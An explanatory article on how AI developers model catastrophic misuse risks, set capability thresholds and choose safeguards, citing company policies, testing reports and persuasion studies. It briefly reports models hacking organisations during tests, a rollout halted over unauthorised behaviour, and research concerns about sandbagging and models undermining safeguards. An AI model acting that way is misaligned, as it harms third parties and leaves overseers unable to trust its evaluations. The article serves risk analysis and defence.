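# Threat modelling for AI-enabled misuse: how developers decide which risks need mitigations

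## What a developer has to decide

Threat modelling for AI-enabled misuse is how the developer of an advanced AI model judges whether the model would give real help to someone who wants to cause mass harm, and how much protection is needed as a result. The main concerns are attacks with biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks on important systems. When a new model does well on tests of biology or hacking, the developer uses this reasoning to decide whether to release it as it is, release it with added safeguards, restrict who may use it, or hold it back.

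Developers have made all four choices. In 2023, Anthropic took only ordinary precautions with its Claude 2 model: a use policy, training to refuse harmful requests, and a filter. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023) explained that the model sometimes gave information about catastrophic misuse that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to raise the risk much.

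OpenAI added stronger safeguards to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November 2026. Three weeks before the release, it gave access to SecureBio, an independent group that tests models for biological risk. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the biological filters switched off scored about 61 per cent on a set of hard virology questions, against an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. That version also refused only 2.1 per cent of requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the weakness, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request even without the filters.

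Google chose restriction for Gemini 4 Argon: as AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported in September, the company withheld the model from the public "for now". Anthropic went further in November and paused the general release of its newest models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that pick out dangerous requests and answers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the classifiers were not yet at the standard that more capable models require. (The six weeks in that headline are a different delay, in the early training of Anthropic's next model, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.)

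The form of a release limits what a developer can do later. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) notes that anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, whether the weights were stolen or published. A developer that publishes the weights can't take the model back if a danger comes to light afterwards. A dangerous model is also worth stealing while it is only in storage, so the developer may have to start judging the risks well before any release.

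### Misuse, accidents and models that act on their own

In misuse, a person intends harm and uses the model to help cause it. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a weapon is misusing it. A student who follows a model's mistaken advice in a laboratory and poisons a colleague has had an accident. A model can also do damage that no user asked for while pursuing a goal, as happened several times in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic went through 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of the model's unauthorised behaviour.

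One ability can contribute to more than one of these dangers, since a model that hacks well is useful to a criminal and also more harmful if it acts outside its limits. But an analysis of misuse starts from a person with certain skills and aims, and many of the remedies act on that person. The developer can check who users are, refuse their requests, or watch for suspicious patterns across accounts. These measures do little about a model that attacks without being told to.

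### The working terms

The table lists seven terms. The examples all use one invented case, in which a criminal gang wants to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An explicit account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and at which of them an AI model would help | The gang must get into the network, spread through it and lock the files; a model would help most with getting in |
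| Threat actor | The person, group or state that a threat model supposes, with its skills, money and time | Five people who can run hacking tools they have bought but can't write their own |
| Baseline | What the threat actor could do without the model | With search engines and bought tools, the gang can break into small clinics |
| Uplift | How much more the threat actor can achieve with the model than without it | With the model, the gang can break into large hospitals too |
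| Capability threshold | A level of ability, written down in advance, at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards | "The model can break into a well-defended network without human help" |
| Safeguards | Measures that make misuse harder, such as refusal training, filters, user vetting, monitoring and protection of the weights | The developer blocks requests to attack a network and offers the full model only to security firms it has vetted |
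| Residual risk | The risk that remains once safeguards are in place | The gang may steal the account of a vetted firm |

### From a feared outcome to a safeguard

A developer has to use a chain of inferences to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, because no test measures this directly. The Carnegie Endowment's primer illustrates the chain with a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that many more people could make them.

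1. The feared outcome. The developer decides which harms are grave enough to plan for. Anthropic's 2023 policy had in mind thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. The pathway. Analysts set out what someone would have to do to bring that outcome about, and mark the steps at which a would-be attacker fails today for want of expert advice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the leading developers' industry body, describes two ways of doing this: working back from a catastrophe, or forward from what models can do. It recommends combining them.
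3. The model's ability. Testers find out how well the model performs on the tasks that matter at those steps, or on harmless tasks that resemble them.
4. Uplift to a person. Correct answers help only someone who knows what to ask and can act on the reply. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, whom Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* quotes, put the issue as whether models "enable humans to perform better than with internet-only resources". They wrote in February 2026 that good scores on biology tests had left this unclear.
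5. The change in risk. Uplift adds to the danger only so far as people with the intent exist, would use the model, and would then succeed more often or do more damage.
6. The threshold. The developer compares what it has found with the level it wrote down beforehand.
7. The safeguards. The developer picks protections that block the pathway and judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. Passing a capability threshold does not by itself rule out release. In the Forum's account a further threshold governs that, and it applies to the model with its safeguards on.

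An error at any link carries forward to every later one. If testers fail to elicit everything a model can do, the developer underrates the uplift and the risk, places the model below the threshold and leaves the safeguards off, and no later step reveals the mistake. The Carnegie Endowment notes that a model which seems to lack an ability may show it after different prompting, further training or the addition of software tools. Tests can also overstate ability, because a model that has memorised the answers will look more capable than it is. Or the pathway itself may be wrong. If novices fail mostly because they lack practice at laboratory work, a high score on written questions reveals little about how many of them would succeed with the model's help.

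It's also easy to skip a link in the chain. SecureBio's 61 per cent excludes questions the model refused to answer, so it is evidence about ability, the third link. SecureBio warns that the figure does not describe how much help a user could get with the full safeguards on.

Confidence in each step of a chain does not justify the same confidence in its conclusion. Seven links have six inferences between them. If each inference had a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the whole chain would hold with a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent when the same experts and assumptions shape several links.

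### Two ways to be wrong

A developer may restrict a model that would have done no serious harm. Such a restriction mostly hinders scientists and security workers, because the knowledge they need is close to what an attacker needs. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of biological research skills that speed up drug discovery but could also make a weapon easier to develop. In computing, defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it. When OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026, it warned that its safeguards might block or delay some legitimate requests, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026). In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest model in that series could find security flaws but could not carry out a complete attack alone.

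The opposite mistake is to release a dangerous model without safeguards. If the developer has kept the weights private, it can add filters once it notices the mistake, but users will keep what they have already learned. If it has published the weights, it can't add filters to the copies people have already downloaded.

With the same evidence, a developer that lowers its threshold for requiring mitigations will leave fewer real risks unaddressed but add more mitigations that weren't needed. Better evidence and more precise safeguards can reduce both mistakes. SecureBio scores models on a set of biology questions that counts both refusals of hazardous requests and willingness to answer harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would do well on the hazardous requests and fail on the harmless ones. Deciding how to weigh the two mistakes against each other is harder, and depends on the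 consequences of each.

In many industries, engineers would settle such a question by counting past failures. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts AI with nuclear engineering, where risk estimates often rest on how frequently components have failed. Developers have no such record for mass-casualty attacks carried out with a model's help, and the absence of past attacks is less reassuring than it sounds. If such attacks occurred at a steady average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years would be e^(−λT), which stays above 5 per cent as long as λ is less than about 3/T. Three years without an attack are therefore compatible, at the usual 5 per cent level, with any rate up to about one attack a year.

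The rate is also unlikely to be steady, because each new model may have abilities that the last one lacked. If it does, the old model's good record is poor evidence about the new one. In 2023, Anthropic compared the situation to a car industry in which every new car model had some chance of developing a new and dangerous power. Developers therefore have to rely on threat models, tests and expert opinion. The Forum acknowledges that when developers do put numbers on these risks, they often get them by consulting experts.

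### Promises made in advance

Developers cannot wait for the data to accumulate, so they have tried to decide how they will respond before they know what a model can do. The Carnegie Endowment calls such a promise an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. In its worked example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of success with a weapon of mass destruction. The mitigations must ensure that determined users reliably fail to get that advice from the model and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain its weights.

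The appeal is partly political, because people who expect the dangerous ability soon and people who doubt it will ever arrive can sign the same promise. The doubters expect to have to do little beyond the testing. But most tests are easier than the real task, so a model's failing them is more informative than its passing. The primer therefore recommends a buffer, in which developers introduce safeguards when tests suggest that the ability is near, before anyone has shown that it is present. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the higher of its two thresholds for hacking ability, and that it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules while it continued testing.

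The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, first proposed policies of this kind. Anthropic published the first on 19 September 2023, promising to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its safety measures. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which graded each risk from low to critical, before and after safeguards, and permitted release only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, most of them built around capability thresholds. Companies have revised their policies as models improved. In August 2026, the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework,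 Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds.

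## How a threat model is built

The value of a promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability depends on which capability developers choose, and they use a threat model to choose it. They name an outcome to prevent, describe who might cause it, and divide what that person would have to do into stages. They then look for the bottleneck, the stage at which most attempts would fail, and ask whether an AI model could get someone past it. They estimate the scenario's scale and likelihood to decide how much effort it deserves.

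Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers known weapons that individuals or small groups with modest resources might make. The second covers novel weapons that a better-resourced programme might design to be worse than any seen so far.

### A small group with a known weapon

With known weapons, the outcome Anthropic wants to prevent is a mass killing by people who would otherwise have done far less damage. To give an idea of the scale, it cites a United Nations forecast that Covid-19 would cost the world economy nearly $8.5 trillion in lost output over 2020 and 2021. Pathogens that could cause a pandemic come first in its analysis. A chemical attacker would probably have to combine many smaller attacks to do comparable harm, and each of them would be a chance to catch the attacker. (Anthropic leaves radiological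 and nuclear weapons out of the analysis because scarce materials, more than missing knowledge, hold those attackers back.)

The attackers in this model have limited resources and basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic describes their motives only as varied and sometimes unknown. Motive still affects the analysis, because a gang that wants a ransom has no reason to start a pandemic. Counting everyone with enough skill and money would therefore greatly overstate the number of people who might try.

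Analysts need to divide the path to harm into stages narrow enough to test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages, each with its own test questions. Anthropic's public account is less detailed and treats production as a complex process that takes months. Developers deliberately withhold some details because a precise list of steps and obstacles would help an attacker. As a result, outsiders can't check whether the developer has found the right obstacle.

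Anthropic thinks the bottleneck is knowledge and skill, and that a sufficiently capable model could raise novices to the level of experts. Because the work takes months, the company expects a non-expert would have to consult the model dozens of times, over weeks or longer. Anthropic therefore worries less about a trick that makes the model answer dangerous questions for an afternoon than about one that keeps working throughout a long project. It concedes that someone might instead get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. Its filters would still apply then, but Anthropic would be less confident in them.

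Anthropic gives the threat priority even though its likelihood appears low, since terrorists have rarely used such weapons and have caused limited casualties when they did. Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size, and a pandemic would cause enough harm that even a few attempts would matter.

### A programme with a novel weapon

For novel weapons, Anthropic changes almost every part of the threat model. The attacker is a moderately resourced programme, perhaps a team with expert backing or a secret state project, and the feared damage is far greater than that of Covid-19. Such a programme has its own scientists, so it would gain little from an AI model that explains textbook biology. Anthropic is concerned about an AI model that could contribute as a group of world-class experts would, by suggesting hypotheses and improving designs.

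Such a weapon would harm people only if a well-resourced group tried to develop it in breach of international agreements, succeeded, and then released it, on purpose or by accident. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely.

Anthropic admits that it has no detailed threat model for novel weapons and has not identified which kinds of help from AI would matter most. Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, scored 0.603 on questions about the creative engineering of harmless biological agents, while people with doctorates scored 0.14. Without an account of what limits a weapons programme, it is hard to tell whether that difference is alarming. Anthropic also considered the test a weak signal. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low but with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from known weapons as very low but not negligible.

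In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel weapons to whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, which it treats as the bottleneck. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path. Anthropic has since applied the test to Claude Mythos 5.1. According to an outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, it concluded that a well-resourced team could not use the model in place of extremely specialised experts. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that Anthropic's threat model for these weapons is still less formal than its threat model for misaligned AI.

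### Why the bottleneck matters most

Concentrating on one obstacle makes sense if most attempts really do fail there. Take an invented attack with three stages, in which the attacker has a 0.9 chance of getting through the first, 0.5 the second and 0.1 the third. If the stages are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045.

A model that makes the easy stage certain raises the overall chance of success from 0.045 to 0.05. A model that helps only with the hardest stage, raising its chance from 0.1 to 0.3, triples the overall chance to 0.135. Making a stage with chance p certain multiplies the overall chance by 1/p, which is about 1.1 for the easy stage and 10 for the hardest.

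The same arithmetic limits how much a model can raise the risk if it can't help at the bottleneck. Even if the model went from no help to perfect help at both of the other stages, the attacker's chance of success would rise only to 0.1, a little more than double what it was.

In practice, the stages are not independent, mainly because the same person attempts all of them. Suppose that one attacker in ten is an expert who gets through every stage, and that the other nine always fail at the last. The average chances of passing each stage can still be 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, but the overall chance is 0.1, more than twice the 0.045 given by multiplying them. Perfect help with the middle stage would double the risk if the stages were independent, but here it adds nothing, because the experts don't need it and the others still fail at the last stage.

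A flaw from an early stage can also cause a failure months later, and a model good enough to help at one stage will probably help at several. So for each type of attacker, the analyst needs the chance of passing each stage given that the same attacker has passed the earlier ones. The chance of passing stages A, B and C is then P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

### Starting from the catastrophe

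In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026), Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes and looks for the causal paths that might lead to them, which it calls threat scenarios. From each scenario it derives the "enabling capabilities" a model would need to contribute, and then designs tests for those capabilities. An outcome qualifies only if Meta can trace a path to it and simulate at least one scenario along that path. Meta's reason for starting with outcomes is that the ones worth preventing change more slowly than models' abilities. Meta also separates attackers by skill before it tests any model.

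Four of its entries, in shortened form, show how the derivation runs.

| Catastrophic outcome | Threat scenario | Example of an enabling capability |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper or easier cyberattacks that cause mass casualties or large financial losses | Attackers break into an organisation with typical defences, to demand a ransom or steal its most valuable secrets | Running a whole intrusion without setting off alarms |
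| Fraud and extortion that cause losses on the same scale | Scammers automate the choice of victims, the conversations and the movement of money | Managing tens of thousands of realistic fake accounts |
| The spread of known, medium-impact chemical or biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill | A small cell gains enough scientific ability to succeed at complex laboratory work | Explaining technical material to a non-expert |
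| A high-impact biological weapon with novel capabilities | A group with extensive resources speeds up its development | Planning and carrying out work with biological design tools |

Another of Meta's outcomes, in which a skilled, well-resourced group makes a known high-impact weapon, falls between Anthropic's two threat models. Such a group needs less help than novices, so a little might be enough.

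The weakest step in the derivation is from the scenario to the capability. The small cell in the table has to succeed at practical work, but the capabilities Meta lists for it are all forms of knowledge or explanation. A model could have all of them without making the cell much more likely to succeed. Meta says it tries to simulate whole pathways because a catastrophe depends on many things besides the model. It also acknowledges that it can't have anticipated every scenario.

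### Many attempts and quick feedback

Someone making a biological weapon may work for months before finding out that an early step failed. An intruder in a computer network often learns within minutes whether a technique worked, and can try it again elsewhere. If the attack with a 0.045 chance of success were aimed at 50 targets, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.955⁵⁰, or about 90 per cent. If relieving the bottleneck raised the chance of success per target to 0.135, the attacker would need only 16 targets for the same result.

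An AI model can matter in cybercrime without making anything newly possible, because it lets the same people do more with less money or time. Meta's cyber scenarios require an attack to take "significantly less cost and/or time" than it would without frontier AI. The typical cybercriminal wants money, a far more common motive than wanting to cause a pandemic, and can choose whichever victims are easiest to attack. Most of the damage is financial, although Meta also plans for attacks that cause mass casualties.

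Skilled people's time is often the bottleneck for attackers. One of Meta's scenarios concerns flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. A model with the right tools can do this work itself, rather than only advise, because the work consists of reading, writing and running code. Meta therefore treats automating any step that currently holds attackers back as something to test for.

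A stronger model does not necessarily leave attackers better off, because defenders have to find flaws too. Meta commits to studying how a dangerous capability would affect each side, given the skills and funding each actually has, and to considering whether to release it to defenders on better terms. In biology, however, Anthropic finds it hard to imagine AI-assisted countermeasures outweighing the risks that AI adds.

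Cyberattacks also give more warning than mass-casualty biological attacks, for which the first clear evidence that a threat model was wrong might be the attack itself. Security firms have learned how attackers work from the traces left by small and failed intrusions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Q. Zhang, 2026) describes the best-known result, Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an attack into seven stages based on years of observation. Developers can add what they see on their own systems. For example, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* describes cyber operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

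The two kinds of attack also seem to differ in how long they take. Zhang cites the security firm Mandiant, which found that intruders in 2025 spent a median of 14 days inside a network before detection. In a dataset of American terrorism cases, about half of the plots with usable dates took more than three months to plan. The comparison is only rough, because the terrorism figures cover preparation while Mandiant's cover the intrusion itself.

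### Whom the tests are meant to model

In his paper, Zhang complains that developers test models without making clear which attacker they have in mind. In April 2026 he surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers and extracted every description of a threat actor. The most specific came from the start-up Magic, which described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no threat actor.

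The omission makes results hard to compare. Two developers may both report that a model gives little uplift when one measured from a student's starting point and the other from a professional's. It also leaves testers without a basis for practical choices, such as whether to count a hacking task as solved if the model succeeds once in 100 tries. That depends on whether the attacker is able to try that many times.

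Zhang proposes that developers describe every actor by six attributes: skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and facilities, money, and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. The levels for money, for example, run from under $1,000 to over $10 million and reflect what real attackers have spent. Developers would fill in the profile before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan before they know its results.

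Zhang works through two cases. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who acts alone, has access to a shared university laboratory and less than $1,000, and can spend months on the plan. This person already knows the field, so Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps people with doctorates plan a long project, rather than testing factual knowledge. The other case is a group of five criminals with rented infrastructure, a moderate budget and a few days. They know little about their target, so a good test would measure how much faster they can learn about it with a model's help. A label such as "moderately capable" would fit both cases, even though they call for different tests.

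One objection is that developers have good reasons to fear different attackers, and that a common scheme would constrain them. Zhang answers that the scheme only makes their disagreements visible. That seems right, but a shared vocabulary doesn't guarantee careful use. In Zhang's first example, the code puts the researcher among people who can run and control their own models, while the description mentions little experience beyond consumer chatbots. The scheme also covers what an actor could do but not their motive, so a developer would still have to estimate how many such people exist and want to cause mass harm.

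Anthropic says it can't tell how much its models would help attackers in practice, partly because it is uncertain about attackers' characteristics and skills. Another reason it gives is that experts disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to convey in text.

### Can written advice replace practice?

If tacit knowledge is the bottleneck for biological weapons, a model that only gives advice may not make the hardest stage much easier. Zhang cites Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which found that a lack of tacit knowledge held back past weapons programmes, even though these had far more money and staff than a small group would. A bioengineering researcher argues in War on the Rocks that every conceivable route to the release of an AI-designed virus still requires a trained technician. The article also cites a trial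 in which chatbots did not help novices enough to change their overall success at laboratory work.

Others think text can do more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose AI can already supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, diagnose laboratory errors and give advice by video and audio while the user works. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats practical execution as the main barrier to building a weapon, and warns that models may now be better than experienced staff at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) suggests that models may be lowering the barriers of both expertise and tacit knowledge.

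However, none of this evidence comes from laboratory work. The testers planted the errors in the protocols, and spotting an error on the page is easier than working out why one's own experiment failed. The novices in the uplift study worked only on computer-based tasks. That study also raises the possibility that bad advice would hinder an attacker, because a misleading answer can make someone more confident while leading them to an approach that fails.

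Much of the dispute depends on what people mean by tacit knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins, whose categories Zhang uses, divided it into weak, somatic and communal forms. Weak tacit knowledge is what people could explain but usually don't, such as an unwritten trick that everyone in a laboratory knows. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as a steady hand, and communal knowledge comes from living and working among practitioners.

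An AI model can plausibly pass on experts' unwritten tricks. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a study from outside biology, describes how a model can infer the rules behind experts' decisions and turn them into steps for novices. But the method needs a record of what the experts did, and such records are presumably scarce for weapons work. Manual skill is harder to pass on, because even someone who has read a perfect description of a movement still has to practise it.

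The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports results on multiple-choice questions that OpenAI wrote with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, including some that only people who had tried a protocol themselves should be able to answer. Every model scored above 63 per cent, the score of a doctoral expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent. A multiple-choice test can include only knowledge that an expert has managed to put into words, so this one covers unwritten tricks fairly well but manual skill hardly at all.

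Part of the disagreement also disappears once the threat model specifies the actor. For a novice, manual skill may well be the main obstacle, and a model's written advice may do little about it. But the researcher in War on the Rocks estimates that tens of thousands of workers already have the necessary laboratory skills. For one of them, the obstacle is more likely to be design or planning, where a model could help a great deal, and the risk depends on how many of those workers would want to try. The obstacle may also change over time. The same researcher expects automated laboratories to become more common in the 2030s, and these could carry out some steps that technicians now do by hand.

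## Which dangers get on the list

People could misuse a general-purpose AI model in more ways than any developer can study, and each danger a developer takes on needs its own threat model, tests and safeguards. Anthropic says it would rather give a few risks extra attention than divide its effort among many. Other developers have made the same choice, so their policies on catastrophic risk cover a short list of dangers and leave the rest to ordinary rules and teams. The choice isn't entirely theirs, since EU rules require them to assess certain risks.

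### The industry's taxonomy

The Frontier Model Forum gives four features of the risks that belong in these policies. An AI model must make the harm easier to cause, or worse, than it would be with existing tools such as search engines. The harm must be severe and widespread, for instance tens of billions of dollars in economic damage. There must be a credible path to the harm, even if it is unlikely. And the harm could come so suddenly, or be so hard to reverse, that a developer can't count on responding afterwards.

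In June 2025 the Forum said developers were converging on three groups of dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act against human intentions or improve themselves too fast to control. Each of its six members covered at least two of the three. The Forum notes that many countries recognise these dangers and that some already fall under international law, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks. For example, people can agree more easily that a nerve gas attack is a catastrophe than on where political campaigning becomes manipulation.

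Developers who look for the same features can still end up with different lists. Anthropic weighs the likely damage, how much AI contributes to it, the historical record and whether there would be any early warning. Its February 2026 risk report has a threat model for only one kind of misuse, making chemical and biological weapons. It has none for people who use Claude to hack, although a threat intelligence team at the company watches for cyberattacks. OpenAI puts cyberattacks on its main list alongside biological weapons.

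### OpenAI's five criteria

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk must meet all five criteria to get on the company's main list. Only the nuclear example in the table below comes from OpenAI. The others are added for illustration.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | A risk that passes | A risk that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Analysts can identify a causal path from the AI ability to severe harm | A model coaches a novice through making a known biological weapon | A model becomes unbeatable at chess, and nobody can trace a path from there to mass harm |
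| Measurable | OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Automated hacking, which testers can try out on practice networks | Help with nuclear weapons, which OpenAI can't fully study outside a classified setting |
| Severe | The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Someone starts a pandemic on purpose | A gang uses a model to defraud a company of $5 million |
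| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm as described with the tools of, say, 2021 | A person with basic training makes a weapon that used to take experts | A state makes a weapon that it could already make without AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to put it right | A contagious pathogen spreads | Jobs disappear over a decade, which gives governments time to respond |

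An old crime can count as net new if AI lets different people commit it, or lets people commit it on a larger scale or at a lower cost. Ransom attacks on hospitals already happen, for example, but a beginner's ability to attack hundreds of hospitals at once would be new. The last criterion can exclude even very large harms, such as gradual job losses that might cost far more than hundreds of billions of dollars.

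### Tracked and research categories

OpenAI's main list has three risks, which it calls tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. For each, OpenAI maintains a threat model, sets High and Critical thresholds, tests new models against them, and prepares safeguards. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have good enough safeguards in place before releasing it.

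These categories have had practical consequences. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, by 1 September 2026 the company had settled its doubts about Astra and concluded that it met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. In November, the company offered another model with the same rating only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

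Research categories are for abilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria. OpenAI works on threat models and tests for these categories and reviews them from time to time, but sets no High or Critical thresholds for them. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy (carrying out something like a cyberattack without human direction), and a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running.

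The other two research categories cover models that undermine the developer's safeguards and models that deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Such a model might do no direct harm but could make OpenAI's conclusions about a tracked danger unreliable. For instance, if a model might be sandbagging on biology questions, OpenAI may use a high estimate of its true ability. A research category can therefore affect a release, but mostly through what it implies for the tracked categories.

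### From four kinds of weapon to two

Anthropic used to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. By February 2026 it had narrowed the analysis to chemical and biological weapons "for the time being", because scarce materials are the main bottleneck for the other two. Anthropic still works with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories. It cited the need for fissile material and specialised equipment, and the secrecy that prevents a company from studying the subject fully. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticises much of the update but accepts this change because he considers biology by far the biggest of the four threats. Google DeepMind still assesses all four kinds of weapon as one group.

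The argument that a lack of fissile material holds attackers back works well for a small group. But a state that already has the material may lack expertise instead, and a model could help with that. The argument is also weaker for radiological weapons, which don't need fissile material. The case for leaving those off the list depends more on severity, and OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones.

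Anthropic ranks chemical weapons below pathogens that could cause a pandemic. To illustrate why, suppose a catastrophe took ten chemical attacks and the police had a one in five chance of stopping the attacker at each. The attacker would have about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of completing all ten. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, so the attacker would not need to attack again. Anthropic consulted SecureBio and Deloitte before deciding on this ranking, and says it will keep examining chemical threats.

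OpenAI also puts biology first, and uses its biological tests to judge whether a model has reached the High or Critical level for chemical weapons. That saves effort, but the tests might miss a model that is unusually good at chemistry but only average at biology.

### Persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a category for persuasion. Its Critical level, as quoted by Mowshowitz, described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and did not make it a research category.

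OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria, and pointed to its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and mentioned its support for technical standards and state laws that would help people trace where online content came from. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists other ways OpenAI would deal with persuasion, including limits on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

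Mowshowitz suspects that the real obstacle was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He agrees that a developer has less reason to prepare for a harm that society can repair once it starts, but argues that people who have been persuaded may not want to change their minds back, and that a persuasive enough model could convince its users that it wasn't especially persuasive. He adds that no law or standard could cope with a model at the old Critical level, and that such a framework is meant to track abilities long before they become dangerous. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split on the update as a whole. Some praised its clearer categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were worried.

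Mowshowitz fears a model far more persuasive than any that researchers have tested. That gap is a good reason to hold off on strict safeguards, but not to stop measuring persuasiveness within the framework.

Google DeepMind took the opposite course in September 2025, when it announced a new capability level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). The level remains in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026). A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" over the course of its interactions in certain high-stakes settings, and so add to expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially, because research on the subject is at an early stage.

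Google DeepMind agrees that manipulation would cause harm more slowly than some other kinds of misuse and that society can defend itself against it. It treats these facts as reasons not to tighten security around the model's weights. Under OpenAI's last criterion, the same facts could keep manipulation off the list.

Google DeepMind has also built a test for manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2026). Researchers recorded people's attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison without AI or to one of two AI conditions, which differed in how explicitly the model steered them. The researchers then measured attitudes again, along with behaviour, to assess how well manipulation worked and how likely the model was to use it.

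### AI against expert persuaders

A larger set of experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, shows how persuasive current models can be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) released the work, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in June 2026 and later added a follow-up from September.

In the main experiment, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with a model about something unrelated. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Professional canvassers took part in a separate experiment of the same kind.

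| Persuader | Shift in agreement beyond the comparison group, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

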